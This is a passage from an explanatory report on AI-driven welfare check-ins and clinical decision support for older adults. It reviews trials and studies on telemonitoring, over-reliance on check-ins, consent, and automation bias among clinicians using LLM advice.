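Other trials also found no benefit, even though clinicians responded. O'Reilly (2012) reports that in Tele-ERA, nurses and doctors reviewed the readings and the equipment allowed video calls. In a smaller trial, *Mobile Phone-Based Telemonitoring for Heart Failure Management*, a cardiologist handled the alerts and asked patients who seemed to be getting worse to come in. The monitored patients made an average of 3.5 clinic visits in six months, compared with 2.5 in the control group, but they did not have fewer hospital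 admissions. The analysis of admissions included only 82 patients, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

Another explanation is that the warning signs are inadequate. The BEAT-HF researchers themselves suggested that changes in daily weight and symptoms may not give enough warning that heart failure is about to worsen. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 100 people will need to go to hospital unless someone intervenes. Staff act in time on 60% of early flags, and treatment prevents a third of the admissions in those cases:

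| People flagged early enough | Admissions prevented | If staff acted on every flag |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 27 |
| 20 | 4 | 7 |

A better response prevents 11 more admissions when early warning is good, but only three more when it is poor. The benefit is limited by both detection and response, and also by the treatment available, since even a prompt visit from a nurse achieves little if there is nothing useful for her to change.

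TIM-HF2 doesn't show which of these mattered most, because it differed from the earlier trials in more than its staffing. Kim and colleagues list poor targeting of patients among the earlier faults that TIM-HF2 corrected. Its predecessor, TIM-HF1, showed no benefit overall, but there were signs of one in patients who had recently been in hospital and did not have major depression. A direct test would give everyone the same devices and alert rules, then randomly assign some patients to doctors who respond day and night and others to weekday review. Better results in the first group could then be attributed to the day-and-night response.

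The available evidence suggests that a prompt response from someone who can change treatment is probably necessary for monitoring to save lives, but is not enough on its own. This limits how far the TIM-HF2 findings apply to welfare calls, because a neighbour who checks on someone after a missed call can find her on the floor but can't adjust her heart medicines.

AI that sorts readings can provide only part of the monitoring that worked in TIM-HF2, because the trial's doctors also treated the patients they identified. Kim and colleagues present Sentinel, which takes a median of 94.5 seconds and costs $0.34 per reading, as an affordable route to that kind of monitoring. It could plausibly help a small team find the patients who need attention first, but someone would still have to pay doctors to treat them, including at night. A trial that follows patients would be needed to find out whether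 cheaper sorting leads to fewer deaths.

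## How older adults, families and care services come to rely on check-ins

It is reasonable to rely on a check-in for what it can do. A woman whose service promises to send someone if she doesn't answer can stop worrying about lying undiscovered for a week. She is over-relying on the service if she has chest pain one evening and waits to mention it on the next morning's call. Her daughter is over-relying on it if she phones less because of the automated calls, and so is a council that cancels home visits because of them. Researchers have often asked older people what they think of such systems, but have seldom measured whether any of these three kinds of over-reliance occurs.

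### What CareCall's users expected

*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), an early study of CareCall, shows how expectations can exceed what a service provides. The research took place in 2022, when 20 South Korean municipalities were trying out CareCall. The researchers concentrated on Seoul, where they observed workshops with 14 recipients and interviewed five of them. They also interviewed five part-time workers who monitored the calls and ten Naver developers. The recipients were in their 50s and 60s, younger than most people who receive check-ins. They had low incomes and were mostly men. The workshops included only people who had missed no more than a week of calls, which probably left out the least satisfied. Three of the paper's four authors worked or interned at Naver.

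CareCall saved staff time. One staff member looked after 26 people and thought that a call from a human could last 30 minutes. At that length, calling each person twice a week would take 26 hours, but she worked only 16. CareCall's conversations lasted two to three minutes, so she could have listened to a week's recordings in a little over two hours. Staff also learned from the recordings who had a job and friends and who spent all day in bed, and they gave more attention to those they were worried about. Two of the five staff members discovered that people had been in hospital.

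Recipients liked having someone to talk to, and some preferred CareCall to a person. One man found officials' calls perfunctory, another recipient felt sorry for an official who had to phone at the weekend, and a third, who had depression, disliked turning down friends' invitations. Others said CareCall felt like a stranger because it forgot what they had told it. Naver later tried to fix this by adding memory.

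Many recipients wanted CareCall to detect emergencies and call for help. The developers had decided against this because they did not trust the system to catch every case. People also asked for lunch deliveries, money for treatment, someone to accompany them to the doctor, and repairs to fridges and fans. The response depended on who monitored the calls. Welfare officers, who did this in some municipalities, could enrol the person in a meal programme, but the part-time workers in Seoul could only pass the request on.

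Open conversation probably encouraged these hopes. Callers can tell what a service can do from a keypad menu, but not from a voice that chats about anything. During development, CareCall invited people to go hiking or to karaoke, and the developers had to train it not to make promises such as "I'll call your daughter." Even without such promises, recipients may still assume that a service run by the city can send an ambulance, so the service should tell them plainly, and more than once, that it can't.

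### Waiting for the call

There is no direct evidence on how often people put off seeking help because they expect a check-in. The closest evidence comes from CareLine, a telephone service for older people in Singapore with human staff day and night. *Experiences, perceptions and utilization of CareLine* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 235 of the 9,512 users in its records had rung the service in an emergency, usually for an ambulance. Some users preferred it to the national ambulance number because the staff knew them and spoke their dialect. One also wanted to avoid a charge if the problem turned out to be minor.

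Relying on CareLine in this way is mostly justified because someone answers at any hour and can send an ambulance, although the extra step may delay help. It would be dangerous to rely in the same way on an automated service that calls twice a week and has nobody on duty at night.

Heavy use is not necessarily over-reliance. Sixty-four people, fewer than 1% of users, made 68.5% of all calls to CareLine. Lim and colleagues say that frequent calls could reflect engagement, dependency or unresolved problems. Their figures imply that about 57 of the 64 had made an emergency call (24.2% of the 235 users who had done so), compared with about 2% of other users. This suggests that many frequent callers had serious needs, though someone who rings hundreds of times a year also has more chances to report an emergency.

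### Following the machine's advice

Older people generally do not report trusting AI. *Generative AI use before medical visits* describes a Polish social media survey in which people who had used AI for health questions rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The average was 4.21 among those aged 25 to 34 and 1.76 among those aged 65 or over. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers and found mostly low acceptance of these agents, for reasons including privacy and harm to independence.

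However, low trust may not protect people from bad advice. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave two moral dilemmas to 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 younger adults in Japan. One was whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five, and the other was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Participants rated each action from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), read a ChatGPT-written argument against their answer, and rated the action again.

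| Participants who reversed their judgement | Aged 65 to 83 | Aged 19 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley | 39% | 23% |
| Pushing the man | 41% | 32% |

The overall age difference in reversals could be due to chance (P = .08), but older participants also moved further along the scale in the first dilemma, a statistically significant difference. General trust in AI did not predict whether people changed their minds. In both dilemmas, people who found the decision difficult were more likely to change their minds. In the first, people who lacked confidence in their answer were also more likely to do so.

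Neither dilemma has a correct answer, so changing one's mind about a trolley is not a mistake. The researchers also did not test whether the same argument would have been just as persuasive coming from a person. Only 12% of the older group had used an LLM before, compared with 84% of the younger group, so unfamiliarity might explain some of the age difference. But the finding about confidence is relevant to check-ins. Someone who can't decide whether tiredness is worth a call to the clinic has the kind of doubt that made participants persuadable, and she may follow the machine's suggestion even if she would say in a survey that she distrusts AI.

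People can learn to rely less on advice if they find out it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), whose experiments were not specific to older adults, participants relied heavily on LLMs from the start and adjusted once they saw the correct answers. Their reliance fell to about the level expected by chance only when they had been very confident in their own answer and the feedback showed that the model was consistently unhelpful.

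Check-ins rarely give such clear feedback. If a system tells a tired woman to rest and she feels better the next day, she may credit the advice even though she would have recovered anyway. If she goes into hospital two weeks later, she may not connect it with the call.

Without feedback, people tend to judge advice by whether it seems right. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* describes an experiment in which participants found advice more credible when it came from a nurse than from an AI, but whether the advice was intuitive mattered more. *Wearing Trust* (2026) reports that older users of health wearables similarly checked the readings against how they felt. This can work well for people who know their bodies, but it fails when an illness causes few symptoms or familiar ones. The woman with heart failure might accept "get some rest" because she feels tired, but dismiss a warning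 about her weight because she doesn't feel ill.

Obvious errors are less dangerous than plausible ones because people may notice them and stop using the assistant. An older participant in *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* said that after a "totally crazy" answer, "I wouldn't use it anymore".

Experience with technology may not help older adults much in judging AI advice. Chen, Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Empowerment or disempowerment?*, argue that digitally skilled older people in China use generative AI more, and so encounter more false information, without necessarily being better at recognising it. This is plausible, but their evidence is a statistical model of how people move from noticing information to relying on it. An experiment that gave older people both good and bad advice would test the claim more directly.

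### People with cognitive impairment

In the footbridge dilemma, older participants who reversed their judgement scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not. None had a history of dementia, and the group's average score was above that of the general population, so the study does not show how people with dementia would respond. *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (2026), a review of research on trust, found only three studies that focused on people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment.

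*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected accounts of 45 people with cognitive impairment who used AI for health questions, memory exercises, reminders or company. Several of these systems had safeguards against over-reliance, such as refusing to give a diagnosis or asking the user to consult a relative. One man trusted a system more because it would not say whether his dizziness was serious and told him to contact a doctor.

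The same man resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Another could not change the time of a reminder without a second person's face scan. That is a lot to require to prevent a small mistake. A service could let him move the reminder himself and require confirmation only for something riskier, such as a change to his medicines.

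People with severe impairment appeared to object much less, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards suited them. The researchers interviewed 31 people directly, all with mild or moderate impairment. For the other 14, who included everyone with severe impairment, they relied on doctors or relatives. One caregiver said of a patient, "She just does whatever she's told." If she responds to check-ins that way, her agreement doesn't show that she has understood the advice, and someone else has to judge whether it is right. Some doctors and relatives in the study already reviewed suggestions before the person acted on them.

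### Families who call less

One CareCall user thought the calls would lead some people to see less of others, and Jo and colleagues suggest that families might visit less if they believe a machine is keeping their relative safe. The concern is reasonable, but neither Jo and colleagues nor the other researchers discussed here measured how often families called or visited before and after check-ins began.

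The Pyeongchang programme provides some ambiguous evidence. Jang and colleagues found that caregivers felt less like the sole support, though the researchers asked specifically whether the relative seemed to expect care "as if you were the only one they could depend on". The average answer fell by 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

A daughter might give a lower answer because she is relieved that health centre staff now share the responsibility, because she has stepped back, or because her mother has stopped asking her for help. The score would be the same in each case. About a quarter of the caregivers were spouses, for whom calling less often would seldom be an issue. Researchers could distinguish relief from withdrawal by asking both generations how often they spoke and met, at the start and again after six months.

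Whether withdrawal does harm depends on how much the daughter used to notice. Suppose she would spot half of her mother's health problems through her own calls. A check-in might catch 80% of problems if her mother talks freely, but only 30% if she says little. If the two catch problems independently, the results are:

| Problems noticed | Daughter only | Daughter and check-in | Check-in only |
|---|---|---|---|
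| Mother talks freely | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Mother says little | 50% | 65% | 30% |

Even if her daughter stops calling, the talkative mother is safer with the check-in, though she may be lonelier. The quiet mother is safer only if her daughter keeps calling, and the service leaves her worse off if her daughter stops. The percentages are invented, but the example is another reason to tell families when a call was inconclusive.

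### Who may hear what was said

A check-in can catch a problem only if the person is willing to mention it, which may depend on who else will hear. One CareCall recipient felt more comfortable with the AI "because it's not a human and doesn't have feelings", but staff could listen to the recordings. Recipients had consented to the collection of health information, though they may not have had this in mind during a call. Reminding them can make them guarded or uneasy. A man in Meng and colleagues' study said that because a system told him it was recording, "I don't dare to say everything." Another man who was told the same thing felt uneasy because he did not understand what it meant.

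Viranda and colleagues asked the 80 participants in the ARC study how comfortable they would be with different uses of their data, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average comfort was 5.50 for ARC using the data to personalise its support, 5.28 for sharing it with clinicians and 5.05 for sharing it with care partners, such as relatives. Across these three uses, average comfort was lowest for reminiscences (4.59) and voice recordings (4.90).

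This does not mean that participants trusted AI more than their families, because the differences were small, the situations were hypothetical, and using data for support is a different purpose from passing it on. Participants also answered the questions about sharing data on the second day and those about ARC's own use of data on the third, when they had more experience with ARC. The result does suggest that a person's consent to talk to a machine should not be treated as consent to share what they say with family.

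Viranda and colleagues recommend separate permissions that people can change. For example, a woman could let the system use information about her sleep but keep it out of summaries for her family. This would affect how far the family could rely on those summaries. If a mother has kept her low mood private, a "no concerns" message would mislead her daughter. It would be better for the service to tell the daughter that the call took place and that the summary covers only the topics her mother has agreed to share. The service should also agree with the mother in advance what it will disclose in an emergency.

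Consent is harder when monitoring is continuous. Rowlands (2026), in *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, summarises an article by Steven Blum, who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away. The device records coughs, toilet flushes and parts of private conversations. Blum sought his father's consent but questions whether someone of that age can fully grasp what he is agreeing to. Age alone is a poor reason to assume he can't. A service could ask him to explain in his own words what the device records and who hears it, and ask again if his memory declines.

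### Services that replace visits

In Seoul, most CareCall recipients already had regular calls from officials, and the AI calls were added to these rather than replacing them, partly because the pilot was short. The benefits recipients described are therefore not evidence that the AI calls would be enough on their own. Some people cried when a member of staff rang, saying they would not otherwise have spoken a word that day.

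Care services still face pressure to replace staff. Jang and colleagues count it as a strength that the Pyeongchang programme is designed to depend less on staff. Whether older adults lose out depends on what contact they would otherwise have. The Seoul worker with 26 people could not have made two long calls a week to each of them, so an automated call may replace no call at all. Cancelling a weekly visit does take away human contact, but none of these studies compared people who lost visits with people who kept them.

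A service can also rely too much on calls by assuming they cover more than they do. Some municipalities wanted CareCall to screen for dementia or ask whether people were taking their medicines. The developers could make such questions more likely but couldn't guarantee that CareCall would ask them. Newer systems follow instructions better, but ARC still left out some required parts of its check-ins. Before a council drops a nurse's medication check, it should confirm from the transcripts that the calls ask about medicines.

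Park, Jang and Hwang (2026), in *What constitutes good care in the context of depopulating rural Korea?*, interviewed 16 village care managers in Jeongeup in late 2023. The managers thought technology could improve safety and access but could not replace sincerity, respect and company. One described taking cold water to older people who spent their days watching cars go by. The older people later began stopping by with a cucumber or a squash, just to chat.

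These managers know the area well, but they have a professional interest in human care, and the researchers did not interview older people or their families. One manager, however, said that services overlapped too much, since residents already had visits from a caregiver and from someone at a centre, and considered many of the services nearly identical. An automated call could replace some of the overlapping visits with little loss, as long as somebody kept visiting.

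The case for automated check-ins is strongest when the older person chooses them. Some CareCall recipients found a machine less of a burden than a person, and others may accept some danger in exchange for privacy. When Blum defended his father's decision to stay at home, a friend replied that when she was old, "I'd like the right to fall down." But someone who accepts an automated call because they would otherwise have no contact has not chosen it over a visit. A council could offer both calls and visits for a trial period, let people switch back, and count how many human contacts each person has before and after.

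Automated check-ins would also need to replace the practical help that visitors give. A nurse visiting a woman with heart failure could check her ankles for swelling. In Jeongeup, a care manager put an older person's phone on airplane mode for an interview. The older person didn't know how to switch it back and asked the manager to do it before leaving. If the manager had forgotten, every automated call would have failed until somebody came to the house.

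## How clinicians respond to right and wrong suggestions

Suppose software marks the 68.8 kg reading from the woman with heart failure for review within 14 days. A nurse who would otherwise have rung her that day accepts the rating and doesn't ring. This is an error of commission, a form of automation bias in which someone follows a machine's wrong advice. If the software had not flagged the reading and the nurse had therefore missed the weight gain, she would have made an error of omission. Clinicians can also wrongly reject good advice, such as a correct recommendation to ring the woman at once.

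Someone who trusts software more in general will reject less good advice but follow more bad advice. Researchers therefore need to measure both.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without it. One method is to ask for an answer, show the machine's advice and then let the clinician revise. Two measures cover the cases in which the clinician and the machine disagreed and one of them was right:

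Adoption of right advice = cases where the clinician switched to the right advice ÷ all cases where the clinician was wrong and the advice was right

Resistance to wrong advice = cases where the clinician kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was right and the advice was wrong

A clinician who follows every suggestion scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who ignores every suggestion scores the reverse. Ideally, a clinician would score 100% on both.

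*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to test CORA, an LLM-based assistant that searches medical texts and cites the passages behind its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and its citations, judged whether each cited passage supported that choice, and gave a final answer.

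Physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted CORA's advice in 110 of the 171 cases where it was right and they had been wrong (64.3%), and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where it was wrong and they had been right (64.6%), so they were neither following CORA blindly nor ignoring it. They abandoned their right answer in the other 17 of those 48 cases. When they abandoned the other six right answers, CORA's answer had matched theirs.

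The rise in accuracy does little to show whether physicians could spot CORA's mistakes. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians would have done better on average by copying it every time. Average accuracy is therefore a misleading test of reliance, because blind agreement raises users' scores when the software is usually better than they are. Copying CORA every time would still be a poor rule for practice, because the researchers used only questions for which CORA had rated its evidence sufficient.

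### When the evidence looks convincing

Chanda and colleagues then separated the decisions by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who found the evidence convincing were much more likely to accept right advice, but also much more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. The difference in how often physicians resisted wrong advice is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 48 decisions, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the resistance rate run from 17% to 53% when the evidence seemed to support the advice, and from 79% to 100% when it didn't.

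It is less clear that the citations caused the difference. CORA showed its sources either way, and the comparison uses physicians' ratings of those sources after they had seen its answer. A physician who was already wavering may have read the passage more generously, in which case changing their mind partly caused the rating. To settle this, researchers would have to assign good and bad citations at random, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

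The physicians often misjudged the evidence. In 23 of the 48 cases, they thought a passage supported a wrong answer. This mistake may be easy to make when a passage covers the right disease or drug but doesn't establish the answer. When no citation seemed supportive, they rejected 23 wrong answers but also 33 right ones.

A check-in system that gives reasons for its recommendations could mislead a nurse in the same way. If it recommends no action for the woman with heart failure and cites her normal blood pressure, the reading may be accurate without explaining her weight gain.

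### Nurses who accepted advice they trusted less

Nurses often see a flag before physicians do, which makes a study of mostly nurses especially relevant. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026) reports a pilot study of 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant assessed 21 short written cases (vignettes) that came with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right.

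The clinicians accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%). The rejection rate is probably a little high because the researchers counted missing responses as rejections. Without those responses, it falls to 13.2%, and the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations rises to 51.7%.

Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, by an average of 0.77 points on a scale from 1 to 7, before anyone told them which were wrong. They seem to have sensed a problem but often accepted the advice anyway. These are group averages, so they do not show that the same person distrusted a recommendation and then accepted it. They do suggest that a service can't rely on a staff survey about trust to find out whether nurses reject bad advice.

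Participants also showed no sign of getting better at catching the software's errors after seeing it fail. The first four recommendations were right. The fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants then accepted 51% of the ten wrong recommendations that followed. The later cases may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that the feedback was useless.

There are other reasons to treat the 50% figure with caution. Choudhury and colleagues recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify their credentials. They also did not ask participants for their own answer before showing the recommendation, so it is unclear whether a nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis was persuaded by it or reached the same diagnosis herself.

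In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) estimated how often doctors' diagnoses match an AI's wrong suggestions by coincidence. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses during every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only 140, chosen at random. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if it was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden.

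Many of the doctors who appeared to follow wrong advice would therefore probably have made the same mistake unaided. The remaining difference of about 17 percentage points could be due to chance (P = .09), although automation bias would predict a difference in this direction. If Choudhury's nurses had matched hidden suggestions about as often, persuasion would explain only a minority of the wrong recommendations they accepted.

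Seeing the assistant's suggestions also helped doctors. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without. The gain seemed to come from hard cases, while accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points in the easiest quarter of cases. That fall would matter for check-ins, most of which are easy. But the researchers classified cases as hard or easy by how well the unassisted doctors had done on them in the same study. If those doctors did badly on a case by chance, it would look both harder and more improved by the assistant, so the pattern may be partly a statistical artifact. At least one author was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

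### Experience, explanations and training

Earlier experiments on medical images found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

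| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled the more experienced radiologists less often, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns probably overstates how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because right suggestions may have raised accuracy in the first column. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

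A much larger study by Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller effect. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of the study's 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image had influenced the AI did not significantly protect against this. That information may not tell a clinician whether the AI's conclusion is right.

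Explanations also seem to add little when the advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation of it. The further gain from the explanation could easily be due to chance. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients. AI suggestions changed their prescriptions substantially, but explained suggestions had no more influence than unexplained ones. What doctors said about the usefulness of the explanations did not predict whether the explanations affected them, which is another reason to observe what staff do rather than ask them.

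Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six vignettes with help from an LLM. For about half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the LLM's suggestions, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial shows that a course of this length doesn't fully protect staff from being misled by such errors, but because every participant had taken the course, it can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

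Some of this behavior may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez discusses, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. In the intensive-care study, however, AI suggestions significantly changed prescriptions, while seeing what other doctors had prescribed did not. The results may differ because a recommendation from a named expert probably carries more weight than a display of colleagues' doses.

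### Good advice that clinicians don't use

Clinicians who are wary of software can fail to benefit from it. In a trial that Sánchez considers the most rigorous test of open-ended diagnosis, 50 physicians worked through complex vignettes, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% working alone, so the physicians who had access to it made little use of its ability. The trial did not establish why, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

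Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, found a larger benefit from AI help but a similar gap between physicians using the AI and the AI alone. They asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans for difficult lung cancer cases and scored the plans out of 100 against requirements set by an expert panel. Physicians averaged 53.4 without help and 66.3 with the researchers' AI system. On the same cases, the system's own plans scored about 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it.

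The score measures how completely a plan covers the requirements, so a higher score doesn't mean the system would have treated patients better. A physician might leave out something that any colleague would take for granted. The system's plans were shorter, though, so it did not score higher simply by writing more. Several of the authors work for the company that developed the system.

### What happened in Kenyan clinics

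The best evidence about how clinicians respond when treating real patients comes from the 16 Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without an LLM built into the health record. The LLM automatically read the officer's notes and displayed advice with a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. Officers could ignore the advice, even when the signal was red.

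A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the officers' decisions unjustified. At most 232 of those decisions came from officers who ignored the advice, so at least 484 came from officers who followed some or all of it. The most common problem was apparently that officers followed one part of the advice but left out another that the panel thought necessary.

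An experiment that allows only "accept" or "reject" would miss this. In a check-in service, a nurse might ring the woman with heart failure as recommended but not ask her to come in for an examination. The service's records would show that the nurse had acted on the flag.

The panel may have been too harsh on some officers, who had met the patients and could have known things that weren't in the notes. Still, unused advice is one possible reason the trial found no clear benefit for patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the LLM and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Only 1.5% of the patients were over 55, which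 limits what the trial can show about older adults.

Results from an earlier version of the software look more alarming. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that clinicians in the same clinics acted on 58% of its harmful recommendations but only 22% of its beneficial ones. Taken at face value, this would mean that clinicians were more likely to follow the software's advice when it was harmful than when it was beneficial.

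A more likely explanation is that the two percentages measure different things. Clinicians usually had to change their plan to benefit from good advice, but they could sometimes follow harmful advice by leaving the plan as it was. The researchers found that most cases with major safety concerns involved omissions, such as the LLM endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. The gap may therefore reflect a preference for keeping existing plans more than a tendency to favor bad advice.

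Software that endorses a clinician's wrong answer can still do harm, because the clinician loses a chance to notice the mistake. The two measures of reliance do not count these cases, since both the clinician and the software are wrong. In the CORA study, this happened in 44 decisions, and none of the physicians reached the right answer. In a check-in service, a nurse might assume that the woman is tired because she slept badly, and the software might rate the call as no concern, which would give the nurse no reason to look again.

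### Loss of skill

People who rely on software may also become worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the centers introduced AI that points out possible growths, the doctors still did some examinations without it.

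In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is more plausible that the patients examined without AI after its introduction differed from those examined earlier, although the fall remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

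If the fall was real, the doctors may have lost some ability, or they may have searched less carefully after getting used to prompts, which might be easier to reverse. Three months is too short to tell, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe long-term loss of skill as poorly quantified.

Nurses in a check-in service could lose a different skill. A nurse who used to ring 20 people a day learned how each of them normally sounded. If she now reads summaries and rings only the people the software flags, she gets less practice at noticing when someone she knows sounds short of breath. The concern is reasonable, but evidence from colonoscopy can't show whether this would happen or how quickly.

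### From test cases to a queue of check-ins

None of these studies tested how staff respond to check-in flags. Some differences between the experiments and check-ins make wrong suggestions less harmful in check-ins, and others make them more harmful. Participants in most of the experiments had to decide from fixed information, but a nurse who receives a flag can ring the person. If the software wrongly recommends a call and she makes it, she loses about five minutes and learns that the person is well. Commission errors of this kind, in which staff follow a wrong recommendation, are common when most flags are false, but the call usually reveals the mistake.

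Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its advice is easy to check. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, for example, AI support increased the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and the clinician reading the scan could check a suspicious area by looking at it. Nobody has tested whether ease of checking explains the difference in AI's results between screening and open-ended diagnosis. If it does, an alert about a specific weight gain should be safer than a general recommendation such as "routine review", which a nurse could check only by going through the whole case.

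The more dangerous mistakes in a check-in service are reassuring ones, such as a missing flag or an urgency rating that is too low. Nobody has a reason to ring the person after such a mistake, so no call corrects it. These mistakes are also much rarer than the errors in the experiments, where often between a third and a half of suggestions were wrong. In the earlier example of a service that checks on 1,000 people a day, five of whom have a problem, software with Sentinel's error rates would leave about 853 people unflagged, of whom an average of 0.6, or about one in 1,500, would have a problem. An error every few minutes gives participants in an experiment a reason to stay alert, which a nurse lacks after looking through hundreds of unflagged check-ins without finding anything.

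The closest evidence on omission comes from another study that Sánchez describes. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the figures are only a rough guide.

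They are still useful for working out when omission errors would cancel the benefit of software. Suppose that a nurse reviews every check-in. Alone, she notices 71% of problems. With software, she acts on every problem it flags but notices only 39% of those it misses. The combined sensitivity is:

Problems noticed = software's sensitivity + (1 − software's sensitivity) × 0.39

| Software's sensitivity | Nurse alone | Nurse with software |
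|---|---|---|
| 80% (the person talks freely) | 71% | 88% |
| 30% (the person says little) | 71% | 57% |

The software helps the nurse with the talkative person, even though she has become less watchful. With the quiet person, she would do better without it. It helps only when its sensitivity is above about 52%. A nurse would also find it harder to judge someone who says little, so the real loss with the quiet person might be smaller. Still, a system can improve a service's average results while making them worse for the people it assesses least accurately.

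The calculation also assumes that somebody looks at the unflagged check-ins. Many services use software so that nobody has to, and the nurse then notices none of the problems the software misses. This isn't strictly automation bias, because she has no chance to disagree with the software. More experience or better training would not help the nurse, because the woman who is "fine, just tired" would never appear in her queue.

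## How a clinician should weigh a suggestion against their own judgement

Suppose software has marked the 68.8 kg reading for review within 14 days, but a nurse rings the woman with heart failure anyway. The woman says she is fine, yet she has to pause for breath mid-sentence. Although the software rates readings more accurately than most clinicians do, its rating is based on measurements and records, not on how she is breathing during the call. The nurse has to decide how much weight to give the rating against what she has just heard.

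There are three main rules for settling a disagreement between a clinician and the software. The clinician can decide, treating the software's recommendation only as advice. The decision can go to whichever is more accurate at the task. Or either can escalate a case, but both must agree that no further action is needed.

### The clinician decides

The American Medical Association supports this rule. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

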